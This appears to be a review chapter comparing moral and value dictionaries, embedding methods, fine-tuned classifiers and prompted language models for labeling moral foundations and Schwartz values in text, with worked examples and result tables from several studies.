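Each word has a weight for each of the five foundations, which is the share of times annotators looking for that foundation highlighted the word when they saw it. If annotators looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its weight for care would be .8. The actual weight of "tradition" for authority is .13, so annotators looking for authority passed over it about seven times out of eight. A text's score for a foundation is the average weight of its words that appear in the dictionary. Whether a word counts as virtue or vice depends on how positive the highlighted passages were.

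This average includes many everyday words. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* compared the three dictionaries on Reddit posts, and the number of words in a post that appear in the extended dictionary correlated at .98 with the post's length. The dictionaries also share little vocabulary, with 89.5% of the words in the extended dictionary appearing in neither of the other two.

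Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) present a similar tool for Schwartz values in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*. They describe it as a way to assess references to values, a more modest aim than determining what a text endorses or what its author believes. *Validation of the Serbian Value Lexicon* (2023) adapts an earlier list of Schwartz value words to Serbian.

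### One sentence scored by hand

The original dictionary would score the invented sentence "The Greens call the subsidy fair, but farmers need legal certainty, not compassion" as follows.

1. The program removes very common words such as "the" and "but". The standard removal list also includes "not", so the negation disappears. Nine words remain.
2. Three of the nine are in the dictionary: "fair" counts toward fairness, "legal" toward authority and "compassion" toward care.
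3. Fairness, authority and care each score 1/9, or .11. Loyalty and purity score 0.

None of the three positive scores reflects what the speaker endorses. The Greens, not the speaker, call the subsidy fair, the speaker rejects compassion, and "legal certainty" means predictable rules, not obedience. The scores are more defensible as a record of which values the sentence mentions, although the authority score would still be wrong. If the speaker had asked for compassion instead of legal certainty, the scores would have been the same.

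Rehbein and colleagues discuss real examples of two of these errors. In one, a conservative German politician recalls that the Greens were calling for "fair digital markets". In the other, the statement that non-profit journalism needs legal certainty raises a Green manifesto's authority score. The dictionary also counted "sickness" toward purity in passages about sick pay for artists.

Some problems come from the makers' choice of words. The second dictionary lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care. Nguyen and colleagues found that Reddit posts containing "father" scored higher on authority and lower on care than posts containing "mother". A researcher could easily mistake this for a finding about how people describe their parents.

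### Comparing meanings instead of matching words

Embedding methods can score a text that contains no dictionary words. They represent each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Distributed Dictionary Representation, or the seed-word method, averages the vectors of a few seed words for a value, averages the vectors of the words in the text, and compares the two averages by cosine similarity:

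cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If the vectors had only two numbers, the seed words for care might average (3, 4) and a text might average (4, 3). The similarity would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or .96.

This method can connect "nursing the wounded" with care even if neither word is a seed. But averaging discards word order, so the score doesn't capture who needs compassion and who rejects it. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences, a text that expressed a foundation got a higher similarity score than one that didn't in only 51–59% of pairs, when guessing would achieve 50%. Simple word counts did better.

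Contextualized Construct Representation, or the questionnaire method, uses a language model to turn whole sentences into vectors. It compares these with vectors for items from a psychological questionnaire, such as the statement that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. The vectors can reflect word order and context, but a sentence that rejects compassion may still have a vector very similar to that of a sentence that demands it, because both are about compassion.

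### What the makers' own tests show

Graham and colleagues tested the original dictionary on sermons from liberal and conservative American churches. They also had people rate passages containing the dictionary words without knowing which kind of church each passage came from. As expected, liberal sermons focused more on care and fairness, and conservative ones more on loyalty, authority and purity. This is good evidence that word counts combined with human checking can detect differences between groups. But Graham and colleagues had first tried political convention speeches, where the dictionary didn't find distinctive moral content, and moved to sermons because preachers discuss morality openly. According to Rehbein and colleagues, most later users have ignored this limit and treated the dictionary as validated for any text.

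The second dictionary's makers asked crowd workers to write essays about particular moral foundations. Such essays are nearly the easiest case possible. They can show that the dictionary's loyalty words appear when people write about loyalty, but not that those words indicate loyalty in a speech about trade.

The extended dictionary's makers gave it a harder test, on 1,985 news articles they had set aside. Its scores for each virtue or vice correlated with the second dictionary's at between .16 (betrayal) and .62 (harm). Its care scores correlated at .36 with whether an article was about killing, about the same as the two older dictionaries' scores (.37). The makers also used the scores to predict how often people shared an article on Facebook. The extended dictionary's scores explained 2.9% of the variance, compared with less than 1% for the others. Sharing depends on much besides moral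 content, so this improvement is weak evidence that the scores measure the right values.

### Dictionaries and a neural network on the same tweets

Hoover and colleagues compared four methods on their Twitter corpus. They trained a separate classifier on each dictionary's word counts, and another on seed-word similarities, to predict the majority labels. They didn't use the raw dictionary scores as labels. The fourth method was a neural network that learned directly from the tweets. The table gives F1, the positive agreement between predicted and reference labels, across the whole corpus.

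| Label | Original dictionary | Second dictionary | Seed words | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any moral content | .61 | .66 | .71 | .80 |
| Care | .51 | .56 | .48 | .63 |
| Fairness | .47 | .61 | .62 | .70 |
| Loyalty | .40 | .41 | .36 | .43 |
| Authority | .42 | .40 | .36 | .47 |
| Purity | .30 | .33 | .24 | .41 |

The dictionaries' scores for any moral content are worse than they look. About 47% of the tweets have a "nonmoral" majority. If all the others count as moral, a program that labeled every tweet as moral would have an F1 of .69, higher than either dictionary. If we exclude tweets in which annotators saw moral content but didn't agree on a foundation, only 45% count as moral, and the program's F1 would be .62. On single foundations, the dictionaries do much better than a program that gives every tweet the same label. Labeling every tweet as purity, for example, would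 give an F1 of at most .16.

The comparison somewhat favors the seed-word method, because Hoover and colleagues had used it to select most of the tweets, so moral tweets that the method would have missed are underrepresented. The method also did better here than in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, probably because the classifier could combine its similarity scores for all ten virtues and vices.

### 810 party manifestos

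*Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (Stecker and Hopp, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these tools. It covers 810 manifestos from 324 parties in 29 countries, written in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. Stecker and Hopp scored them with the extended dictionary, the two older dictionaries, the two embedding methods and MoralBERT, a language model trained on social media posts that people had labeled. Hopp had helped build the extended dictionary, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

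The researchers first applied all six tools to English versions of the manifestos. They scored each of the 961,455 sentences on every virtue and vice, then averaged the scores for each manifesto. To compare two tools, they used Kendall's tau, the share of manifesto pairs that both tools rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

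Averaged over the foundations, the correlations were so low that Stecker and Hopp see essentially no connection between the tools. The main exception was the correlation between the original dictionary and the second version, which share many words. The questionnaire method also correlated slightly with MoralBERT and the extended dictionary. The tools clearly aren't interchangeable, though an average can hide a higher correlation for one foundation.

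The tools also differed in how well they separated one foundation from another.

| Tool | Average score | Standard deviation | Correlations between its own foundation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | .05 | .05 | Almost none |
| Second dictionary | .06 | .06 | Almost none |
| Extended dictionary | .05 | .01 | Mostly .3 to .5, some negative |
| Seed words | .43 | .03 | Mostly .6 to .9 |
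| Questionnaire items | .06 | .03 | .2 to .8 |
| MoralBERT | .04 | .05 | −.5 to .5 |

With the seed-word method, a manifesto that ranks high on care nearly always ranks high on authority and purity too, so the method may be measuring abstract or emotional language in general. The average scores can't be compared across tools, because a cosine of .43 doesn't mean 43% of a manifesto is moral.

Stecker and Hopp then compared each manifesto's score in its original language with the score of its English translation. The correlations were mostly around .6 for the questionnaire method, mostly above .6 for the seed-word method, and from 0 to above .5 for the original dictionary and its published translations. Stecker and Hopp describe the seed-word method as the least consistent across languages, which doesn't fit these results. They recommend the questionnaire method for multilingual work, partly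 because it came closest to the Manifesto Project's human coding of "traditional morality". That is only one category, so it is little evidence of how well the method measures fairness or care.

### When the choice of tool reverses a result

Low correlations between tools might not matter if the tools all led to the same conclusions. To test whether they did, Stecker and Hopp repeated Linda Bos and Sophie Minihold's 2022 study of whether a party's cultural ideology predicts its moral language. The ideology scale runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Expert ratings were available for 92 of the manifestos.

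More traditionalist parties used less fairness language when measured with the two older dictionaries, but more when measured with the questionnaire method. The extended dictionary and the seed-word method mostly showed no relationship between ideology and any foundation. Depending on the method, a researcher could therefore report that the same manifestos supported moral foundations theory, failed to support it or showed the opposite of what it predicts.

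Stecker and Hopp changed some details of the original study, such as using average scores for whole manifestos instead of classifying single sentences. These changes can't explain why the tools disagreed, because they analyzed all six in the same way. Chance could explain some of the differences. With six tools and ten virtues and vices, about three of 60 tests would be significant at the usual 5% level even if ideology had no effect.

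The results also varied by language. The original dictionary and its translations linked care to traditionalist parties in Dutch- and German-speaking countries, but to parties on the opposite side in English-speaking ones. The parties may really differ between countries, or the translated word lists may measure something different from the original.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier study of moral dilemmas on Reddit. With the second dictionary, every foundation except fairness was prominent in posts about family and marriage, but only loyalty was prominent when they repeated the analysis with a classifier they had trained.

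Frimer had already raised this problem for the original comparison of liberals and conservatives. His 2020 paper replicated the text analysis by Graham and colleagues twice and extended it six times. According to Wang and Inbar's summary, the links between ideology and moral language were inconsistent and depended on the dictionary. They suggest that counts are especially unreliable when dictionary words are rare, because the result then depends on which words are on the list. The topic also matters, because liberals may use more moral language about some issues and conservatives about others.

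### German manifestos coded by hand

Rehbein and colleagues compared dictionary scores with human judgments of 18 short texts, taken from what six German parties wrote about migration, culture and the media in their 2021 manifestos. Two coders labeled each highlighted phrase, or frame, as a moral value, an immoral value, a moral act or goal, or an immoral act or goal. For example, "freedom" is a moral value and "save the planet" is a moral goal. The coders had to follow the speaker's view of what was moral, not their own.

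Four coders then assigned up to two foundations to each frame. Alpha was .56, and all four chose the same label for about half of the frames. This agreement is higher than in most studies of moral foundations, perhaps because the coders saw similar frames grouped together. Rehbein and colleagues kept the labels that at least three coders had chosen.

The researchers calculated how often each text used each foundation, once from each original coder's frames. The two sets of scores correlated at .79 to .98. But both sets apparently used the same agreed foundation labels, so the correlations mainly show that the coders had highlighted similar material, not that two people working independently would have chosen the same foundations.

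The coders found four foundations in the texts (all but purity), and no dictionary correlated significantly with the coders on all four. Rehbein and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a "lack of correlation". The English version of the Multilingual Moral Political Dictionary, which was made for political texts, correlated significantly with the coders on care, fairness and loyalty, but not on authority. The German version did worse, even though the manifestos were in German. With only 18 texts, a correlation has to be at least about .47 to be significant, so the study may have been too small to detect moderate correlations between some of the other dictionaries and the human labels.

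The examples are more convincing than the significance tests. Only about a fifth of the frames named abstract values. Most described acts and goals in ordinary political language, such as "barrier-free accessibility", which the coders labeled as fairness and the dictionaries missed. Sometimes a dictionary matched the right foundation for the wrong reason. For example, one counted "fighting" as harm in a phrase about fighting the causes of flight, which the coders labeled as care because it was about helping refugees.

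Results also depend on how researchers calculate the scores. Suppose two 100-word texts each contain four care words, but the second also contains 12 words for other foundations. If researchers divide the number of care words by the number of all words, both texts score 4% on care. If they divide by the number of moral words only, the first scores 100% and the second 25%. When Rehbein and colleagues used the second method, almost none of the dictionaries correlated significantly with the coders or with each other. They write that researchers often don't explain their choice of method.

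### Do noisy human labels excuse the dictionaries?

A defender of dictionaries could object that annotators disagree with each other too much for their labels to prove a dictionary wrong.

Random errors in the labels limit how well any tool can match them, but the limit is usually well above the dictionaries' results. If a set of human scores has reliability r, a perfect tool would correlate with it at about √r. The lowest correlation between Rehbein and colleagues' coders was .79, which gives a limit of .89. For noisier labels, suppose one annotator's reliability is .3, similar to many kappas in the Twitter corpus. The average of three annotators would then have a reliability of (3 × .3) / (1 + 2 × .3), or .56, and a perfect tool would correlate with it at .75.

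The neural network's results on the Twitter corpus support this. It had to predict the same noisy labels as the dictionaries, and its F1 for fairness was .70, compared with .47 for the original dictionary. The labels therefore contained information about fairness, or at least about the annotators' habits, that the dictionary missed. The objection is stronger for loyalty, where the network's F1 was only .02 higher than the second dictionary's. It is also stronger for the hate speech tweets, where all four methods had an F1 of .13 or .14 for detecting any moral content, possibly because of problems with the labels.

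Systematic errors are more troubling than random ones. If two coders share a mistaken idea of authority, their labels can agree and still make a dictionary look less accurate than it is. But the choice of texts often favors the dictionaries. For example, every article used to produce the extended dictionary's weights or to test it contained at least one word from the original dictionary, so moral reporting that used none of those words was excluded.

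Stecker and Hopp's main comparison doesn't depend on human labels. If several tools are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with the true amount of a value can't add up to more than 1, so four equally good tools could each correlate with it at no more than .5. This limit is only approximate here, because Stecker and Hopp used rank correlations and some of the tools were slightly related. But it means that most of the tools must be poor measures of the foundations in these manifestos.

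### Does more text solve the problem?

Dictionaries are easiest to defend when researchers use them on long texts or large collections, where random errors should largely cancel out, and not to label single sentences. The extended dictionary's developers advise caution with headlines and tweets, which may contain no dictionary words.

The tools disagreed even though the manifestos averaged almost 1,200 sentences each, enough to shrink random errors by a factor of about 34. Some tools gave fairly similar rankings for the original texts and their translations, so they can't all have been measuring pure noise. More likely, each tool measures something fairly stable that differs from tool to tool.

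More text doesn't help if a dictionary makes different errors for the groups researchers want to compare. In this invented example, a dictionary detects half the sentences that express authority in each party's manifestos, but party B writes more often about "legal certainty".

| Share of sentences | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Express authority | 10% | 5% |
| Express authority and contain a dictionary word | 5% | 2.5% |
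| Contain a dictionary word but don't express authority | 1% | 6% |
| Dictionary result | 6% | 8.5% |

Party A expresses authority twice as often, but party B gets the higher score. Adding more sentences of the same kind would make the scores more precise but would not correct the error.

Dictionaries are more defensible for openly moral texts, where a value word is more likely to have its moral meaning. This may also be true of some AI output. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values*, gave ChatGPT the names and definitions of Schwartz values and items from a values questionnaire, then scored its answers with a value dictionary. A dictionary can reasonably test whether an answer to a prompt about benevolence is about benevolence. It is much less suitable for finding out which values ChatGPT favors when the prompt doesn't mention any, because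 the answer may recommend a course of action without using any value words.

For any other kind of text, researchers would need to repeat Graham and colleagues' check on the sermons by having people read the matching passages without knowing which group wrote them. They should also read a random sample of passages with no matches, to look for expressions of values that the dictionary missed.

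## How closely do language models match human value labels?

Language models released by 2025 matched human labels of moral foundations about as well as individual annotators did, and by some measures better. They had more trouble with Schwartz values in single political sentences, where small classifiers trained on human labels beat much larger models given only instructions. These results depend heavily on which labels researchers treat as correct, and two 2025 papers by the same pair of researchers, a month apart, reach nearly opposite conclusions.

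### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest method is to prompt a model with a list of values, perhaps some definitions, and the passage to label. Researchers can also add examples. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, Islam and Goldwasser (2025) add explanations as well, and the model then has to explain its own labels. One post described Fox News hosts who followed strict COVID rules while telling viewers that masks and vaccines were liberal plots. The model labeled the post fairness/cheating and explained that the hosts were being hypocritical.

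Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it on thousands of passages that people have labeled, until its predictions resemble their labels. Researchers often fine-tune small models such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which calculate a probability for each value instead of writing an answer. A fine-tuned model also learns the habits of the people who labeled its training data, which improves its score on test data labeled by the same people.

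The prompted models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores don't show how closely current models can match human labels.

### How the reference label can decide the winner

Researchers usually score models against a majority label or an "any annotator" label. Suppose three annotators and two models label the same 100 passages for care.

| Annotators who marked care | Passages | Marked by cautious model | Marked by sensitive model |
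|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Against the majority label, the cautious model has an F1 (positive agreement) of .90 and the sensitive model .62. When the same answers are scored against the "any annotator" label, the cautious model's F1 drops to .64 and the sensitive model's rises to .83.

A third method is to rank the model among individual annotators by scoring them all against the same reference labels. This shows whether the model does as well as a typical annotator, but researchers still have to choose the reference. The comparison also favors the annotators if their own votes helped determine the reference labels.

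*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 with people on ethical judgments and the reasons for them. It used the majority label for the judgments, but only as a "pragmatic comparison point". For the reasons, it kept the full distribution of moral principles people had chosen, which can reveal when a model agrees with the majority judgment for reasons few people gave.

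### The dispute over moral foundations

In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models recognize moral foundations without fine-tuning. GPT-4, from 2023, did best, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-7B. The researchers concluded that language models were better than people at this task.

Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska reached a much less favorable conclusion in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025). Prompted models did worse than fine-tuned ones on tweets and Reddit comments, missing a lot of moral content even after the researchers tried to improve the prompts.

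Both findings can be right. Bulla and colleagues used a strict majority rule, which left out many subtle cases, so missing a value that only one person had seen did not lower a model's score. Skorski and Landowska counted every such case as a miss.

A month later, Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tried to avoid both rules by estimating how reliable each annotator was. They used about 34,000 tweets from the Twitter corpus, 18,000 comments from the Reddit corpus and 55,000 passages from the news articles behind the extended moral dictionary, with labels from almost 700 people. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which date from 2024 and 2025, without examples.

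Their method assumes that each foundation is truly present or absent in each text, although nobody can observe which. The probability of each possibility, k, is:

P(k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here π(k) is how common k is across all texts, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the chance that annotator 1 gives the label y₁ when k is true. Suppose care is present in 10% of tweets, and each annotator misses half of these and wrongly marks 5% of the others. If only one of three annotators marks a tweet, the calculation gives .1 × .5 × .5 × .5 = .0125 for "present" and .9 × .05 × .95 × .95 = .0406 for "absent". The probability that care is present is .0125 / .0531, or 24%. In practice, the method estimates the error rates from the labels at the same time as these probabilities.

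The table compares Claude Sonnet 4 with the average annotator. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of present labels that an annotator marks and the share of absent labels that the annotator leaves unmarked.

| Balanced accuracy | Claude, Twitter | People, Twitter | Claude, Reddit | People, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any moral content | 75% | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| Care | 78% | 71% | 90% | 76% |
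| Fairness | 82% | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| Loyalty | 81% | 72% | 86% | 71% |
| Authority | 80% | 67% | 83% | 69% |
| Purity | 90% | 67% | 91% | 70% |

Across all three models and datasets, the models missed 19.4% of the foundations that were present, while people missed 52.7%. The models wrongly marked absent foundations 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for people. Skorski and Landowska conclude that models typically rank among the top 25% of annotators. Their results for single foundations support this in 38 of 45 cases, and all seven exceptions involve care or fairness. The ranking is very coarse for the Reddit data, which had only six human annotators.

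The models were worse at recognizing whether a text had any moral content. They were about average on Twitter, and on Reddit DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were near the bottom. GPT-5 mini, another 2025 model, ranked slightly below the middle on loyalty, authority and purity in the news passages.

### Is the models' lead real?

Skorski and Landowska's method probably exaggerates the models' lead, because they added the model as one more annotator before estimating the true labels. The model therefore helped determine the answers it was scored against. In the care example, suppose the model also marks care, and that it misses 10% of tweets that express care and wrongly marks 15% of those that don't. The probability that care is present then rises from 24% to 65%, so the model appears to be right and the two people who said no appear to have missed it. This problem is worst for the news passages,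 which have only about 1.3 human annotations each, compared with 3.8 for tweets and 3.4 for Reddit comments.

Balanced accuracy also favors annotators who mark rare values freely. For purity on Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 7.9% of the comments where the value was present and wrongly marked 9.5% of the others. On average, people missed 55.4% and wrongly marked 3.7%. If purity is present in 2% of comments, as the majority labels suggest, these error rates give an F1 of .28 for Claude and .27 for people. Claude would label about 11% of comments as purity, and people about 4.5%. If people overlook many cases and the true rate is 5%, the F1 scores rise to .49 for Claude and .42 for people.

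Skorski and Landowska also selected posts in which the models had labeled much more moral content than people had. An independent expert agreed with the models' labels in most cases. This suggests that people do miss moral content, but checking only these posts can't show whether people or models make more mistakes overall. Some of the models' labels are also hard to justify. Claude Sonnet 4 marked all five moral foundations in a comment that criticized a therapist for breaching confidentiality. Its explanation for purity was that the comment treated confidentiality in therapy as sacred. By that reasoning, almost any professional rule could count as purity.

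The reanalysis is good evidence that these models were at least as sensitive to single foundations as a typical annotator, but weaker evidence that they were more accurate. Although it models disagreement, it assumes one true answer per text, so it treats an annotator who consistently reads texts differently from the majority as unreliable.

### Fine-tuned models on familiar text

Trager and colleagues compared a fine-tuned BERT with two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, on their Reddit corpus, using the majority label as the reference. The table gives the best F1 for each method. Only Llama was both prompted and fine-tuned.

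| Foundation | Prompt only | Prompt with five examples | Fine-tuned Llama | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .41 | .44 | .54 | .62 |
| Equality | .31 | .33 | .52 | .58 |
| Proportionality | .21 | .21 | .28 | .37 |
| Loyalty | .21 | .21 | .40 | .45 |
| Authority | .22 | .25 | .36 | .40 |
| Purity | .17 | .21 | .31 | .51 |

Giving the models five examples helped very little. Fine-tuning helped a lot, and BERT scored highest on every foundation although it is much smaller than Llama. Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B were small for prompted models, so these scores are little evidence of what larger ones could do.

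BERT's advantage depends on having training data that resemble the test data. When Trager and colleagues trained and tested it on tweets, its F1 was .75 for care, .82 for fairness and .54 for purity. When they trained it on Reddit comments instead, its scores on tweets fell to .53, .35 and .28. The fairness score may have fallen partly because the Reddit corpus splits that label in two. A BERT trained on tweets scored only .43 for care and .34 for purity on Reddit comments.

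### Prompted models on unfamiliar text

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on 16 datasets based on four theories of morality or values. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. On the Twitter, Reddit and news data, the prompted models did worse than Mformer, the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues had fine-tuned on those data. On four new datasets, including short rules of thumb and psychologists' vignettes, prompted GPT-4o-mini beat Mformer on all except a set of 320 arguments.

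Fine-tuning a larger model didn't remove this trade-off. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 of Mformer's examples, but the original model still did best in 12 of 20 comparisons on the new datasets. Fine-tuning on only 50 or 300 examples often made GPT-4o-mini worse.

The prompt mattered too. On Reddit comments, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini did better with one prompt about all five foundations than with a separate prompt for each. F1 rose by .03 to .25, depending on the foundation, and for authority it went from .21 to .43. Chen and colleagues think that models do better when they handle the labels together. Consistent with this, separate prompts worked much better when they included the model's predictions for the other four foundations. Adding definitions, examples or requests for reasoning brought no significant improvement. A prompted model's low score may therefore be partly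 due to the prompt.

One test used liberty, the proposed foundation closest to autonomy. On the rules of thumb, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of .55, about the same as a BERT fine-tuned on that dataset (.54) and well above human annotators (.32). Some of GPT-4o-mini's apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. For example, it marked liberty as present in "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships", but the reference label for liberty was negative.

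### Schwartz values in arguments and political sentences

Chen and colleagues also tested their prompts on Kiesel and colleagues' short arguments. On the American ones, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 (the average F1 over all values) of .44, higher than that of a BERT model trained on arguments from the same set. Here too, a mismatch isn't always the model's error. For example, one argument for banning homeschooling was that it denies children life skills and contact with their peers. The reference labels include tradition, which GPT-4o-mini left out and which is hard to find in the argument.

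Political sentences are harder. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) compared fine-tuned DeBERTa models with prompted models from 2024 and 2025 on the English version of the expert-labeled news articles and manifestos. They varied how much of the document each model received. They also tried adding two short notes, which a program chose from a collection of definitions and guidelines for their similarity to the input. The table gives macro F1 over the 19 values.

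| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and notes | Full document and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base, fine-tuned | .260 | .273 | .314 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | .198 | .219 | .202 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | .215 | .241 | .194 |
| Mistral Large (July 2024), prompted | .208 | .236 | .220 |

The notes helped every model, but the full document helped only the fine-tuned ones. For Gemma, randomly chosen notes worked much less well than relevant ones. DeBERTa benefited almost as much from random notes as from relevant ones, perhaps because it could learn the definitions during training.

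The comparison is uneven because DeBERTa trained on about 45,000 sentences from the same project, while the prompted models saw no examples. Yeste and Rosso therefore describe the prompted scores as a lower bound. Their results show that a small model trained for this task can beat a large one that wasn't, at least on text like the training data. They don't show how well the large model would do with training.

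In their study of single sentences, Yeste and Rosso scored .332 by combining several DeBERTa models, compared with about .28 for the best earlier English system. Prompted and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8B Mistral model did worse. DeBERTa was better at detecting whether a sentence expressed any value, with an F1 of .74. But about half of the sentences express one, so always answering yes would score about .67.

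The experts who labeled these texts didn't agree very well either. Scharfbillig and colleagues report an alpha of .546 for the ten original values and .486 for the 19 refined ones. For the refined values, alpha ranged from .340 among the German-language experts to .680 among the Greek-language ones. These figures cover only cases where two experts highlighted mostly the same words, so they leave out disagreements about whether a passage expressed a value at all, which a model has to decide for every sentence. Macro F1 also weights rare values as heavily as common ones, and no model in Yeste and Rosso's comparison of context and notes reached .18 for humility.

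Inaccurate labels may still produce sensible averages. Scharfbillig and colleagues used the winning program from the 2024 competition to label manifestos from seven countries. Liberal parties scored highest on self-direction, and ecological parties stood out for their emphasis on nature. However, the program had been trained on manifestos from the same countries, so it might do worse elsewhere.

### Six experts and twelve interviews

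Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, compared models directly with individual experts. They used 12 two-hour interviews, translated into English, in which people in China discussed their hopes, worries and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, independently chose the most prominent values in each interview, and their votes determined its top three from Schwartz's ten original values. Agreement among the experts, measured by alpha, was .389.

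Kostina and colleagues estimated how well a person could do by scoring each expert against the combined judgment of the others. They call the average score the human ceiling, but a model could exceed it, just as a fine-tuned GPT-4o agreed with raters of social media posts more than the raters agreed with each other. They tested each model with eight combinations of prompts and ways of dividing the interviews. F1 here is the share of the three values that match, and rank-biased overlap gives more weight to agreement at the top of the list.

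| | F1 | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | .58 | .52 |
| Qwen3-30B (July 2025) | .57 | .37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | .52 | .35 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B (June 2025) | .50 | .30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (2025) | .25 | .18 |

Picking three of the ten values at random would give an F1 of about .30. The smallest model scored below that, and even the experts scored less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Qwen3-30B nearly matched the experts at identifying which values mattered but was clearly worse at ranking them. The F1 gap between the two means little with only 12 interviews, because changing one value in one interview moves the average for a single run by almost .03, which is more than the gap.

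Kostina and colleagues also combined the answers of three models at a time by majority vote. This raised F1 by almost .10 over the models' individual average, probably because their errors partly canceled out. Voting couldn't correct errors that the models shared, and all four models chose security much more often than the experts did.

Qwen3-30B's answers to different prompts also agreed with one another more than the experts' labels did, with an alpha of .548. How much its answers varied on each value correlated only moderately with how much the experts disagreed on that value (a rank correlation of .46). Prompting one model in several ways is therefore a poor substitute for asking several experts.

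## In which directions do language models mislabel values?

Language models make some labeling errors much more often than the reverse errors. In tests on Russian texts, they often labeled concern for everyone (universalism) as kindness to people close to oneself (benevolence), but rarely did the opposite. They also overestimated openness to change in the texts. Models also assign more values to model-written text than to human-written text, although nobody knows how much of that difference is error.

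As with moral dictionaries, averaging over more texts doesn't remove errors that mostly run in one direction. Suppose 20% of a collection mainly expresses universalism and another 20% mainly expresses benevolence. A model labels 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence and 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism, and makes no other mistakes. Universalism appears to make up 14.7% of the collection and benevolence 25.3%. With 100 texts, each share has a standard error of about 4 points, so a researcher should not conclude much from the gap. With 10,000 texts, the standard error shrinks to 0.4 points, but both shares are still wrong by 5.3 points.

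### Which Schwartz values do models confuse?

Those two error rates come from *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten original values. The models received the names of the values, without definitions, and ranked the three that each text expressed most clearly. The main analysis covers 20 models and excludes another because about 42% of its answers contained no usable label.

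The models' first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the reference label was among their three choices 89.2% of the time. In 50.9% of the errors, the first choice was a neighbor of the reference label on Schwartz's circle. The reference label was the second or third choice in 87.5% of these errors, so the models often identified the right part of the circle but ranked the neighboring values in the wrong order.

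Some confusions went both ways, but others went almost entirely in one direction.

| Reference label | Model's label | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models recognized fewer than half of the universalism texts. Chetvergov and colleagues warn that this error can misrepresent a demand for equal access as a story about charity. They also examined 62 texts that at least half of the models had mislabeled in the same way. In 23 of them, the models had labeled concern for everyone as care between individuals. In others, they had labeled rule-following as the safety it brings, inherited custom as obedience, or protective measures as domination.

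A model could produce some of these errors just by overusing one label. To test this, the researchers randomly reshuffled each model's wrong labels among its errors, keeping the number of errors on each value and the number of wrong uses of each label the same. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 30 of them on universalism texts, and 40 of its wrong labels are "benevolence". Reshuffling would label universalism texts "benevolence" about 30 × 40 / 100 = 12 times. If the model made this mistake 24 times, its overuse of "benevolence" would explain only about half of those errors.

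In the reshuffled data, only 24.4% of errors went to neighboring values. Eight confusions, such as labeling universalism as benevolence, were 2.15 to 4.48 times as common as expected from label preferences, and they recurred across models. This is good evidence that the models confuse particular pairs of values. General label preferences distort the totals just as much, so an auditor has to consider them too.

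The missing definitions may explain part of the universalism error. In everyday English, benevolence is kindness toward anyone, so a model could understand a text and still label it benevolence. The human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples.

Two people labeled each text and also had to choose a single value. They chose the same one for 62.4% of the texts, a kappa of .58. Both chose the reference label for 611 texts and agreed on a different value for only 13. This supports the reference labels, but at least one person preferred another value for the other 389 texts, so some of the models' "errors" are probably reasonable readings. Ambiguity can't explain most of the errors, though, because the models' accuracy rose only to 70.6% on the 611 texts, and all eight confusions remained.

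Ordinary text should be harder to label than the texts in this test. Chetvergov and colleagues built the test by having two other models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, label 43,165 candidate texts. They kept the 14,516 on which the two models agreed, then mostly took the highest-scoring texts for each value. This removed many borderline cases, especially for universalism, where GPT-4.1-mini agreed with only 23% of ValueLlama's labels.

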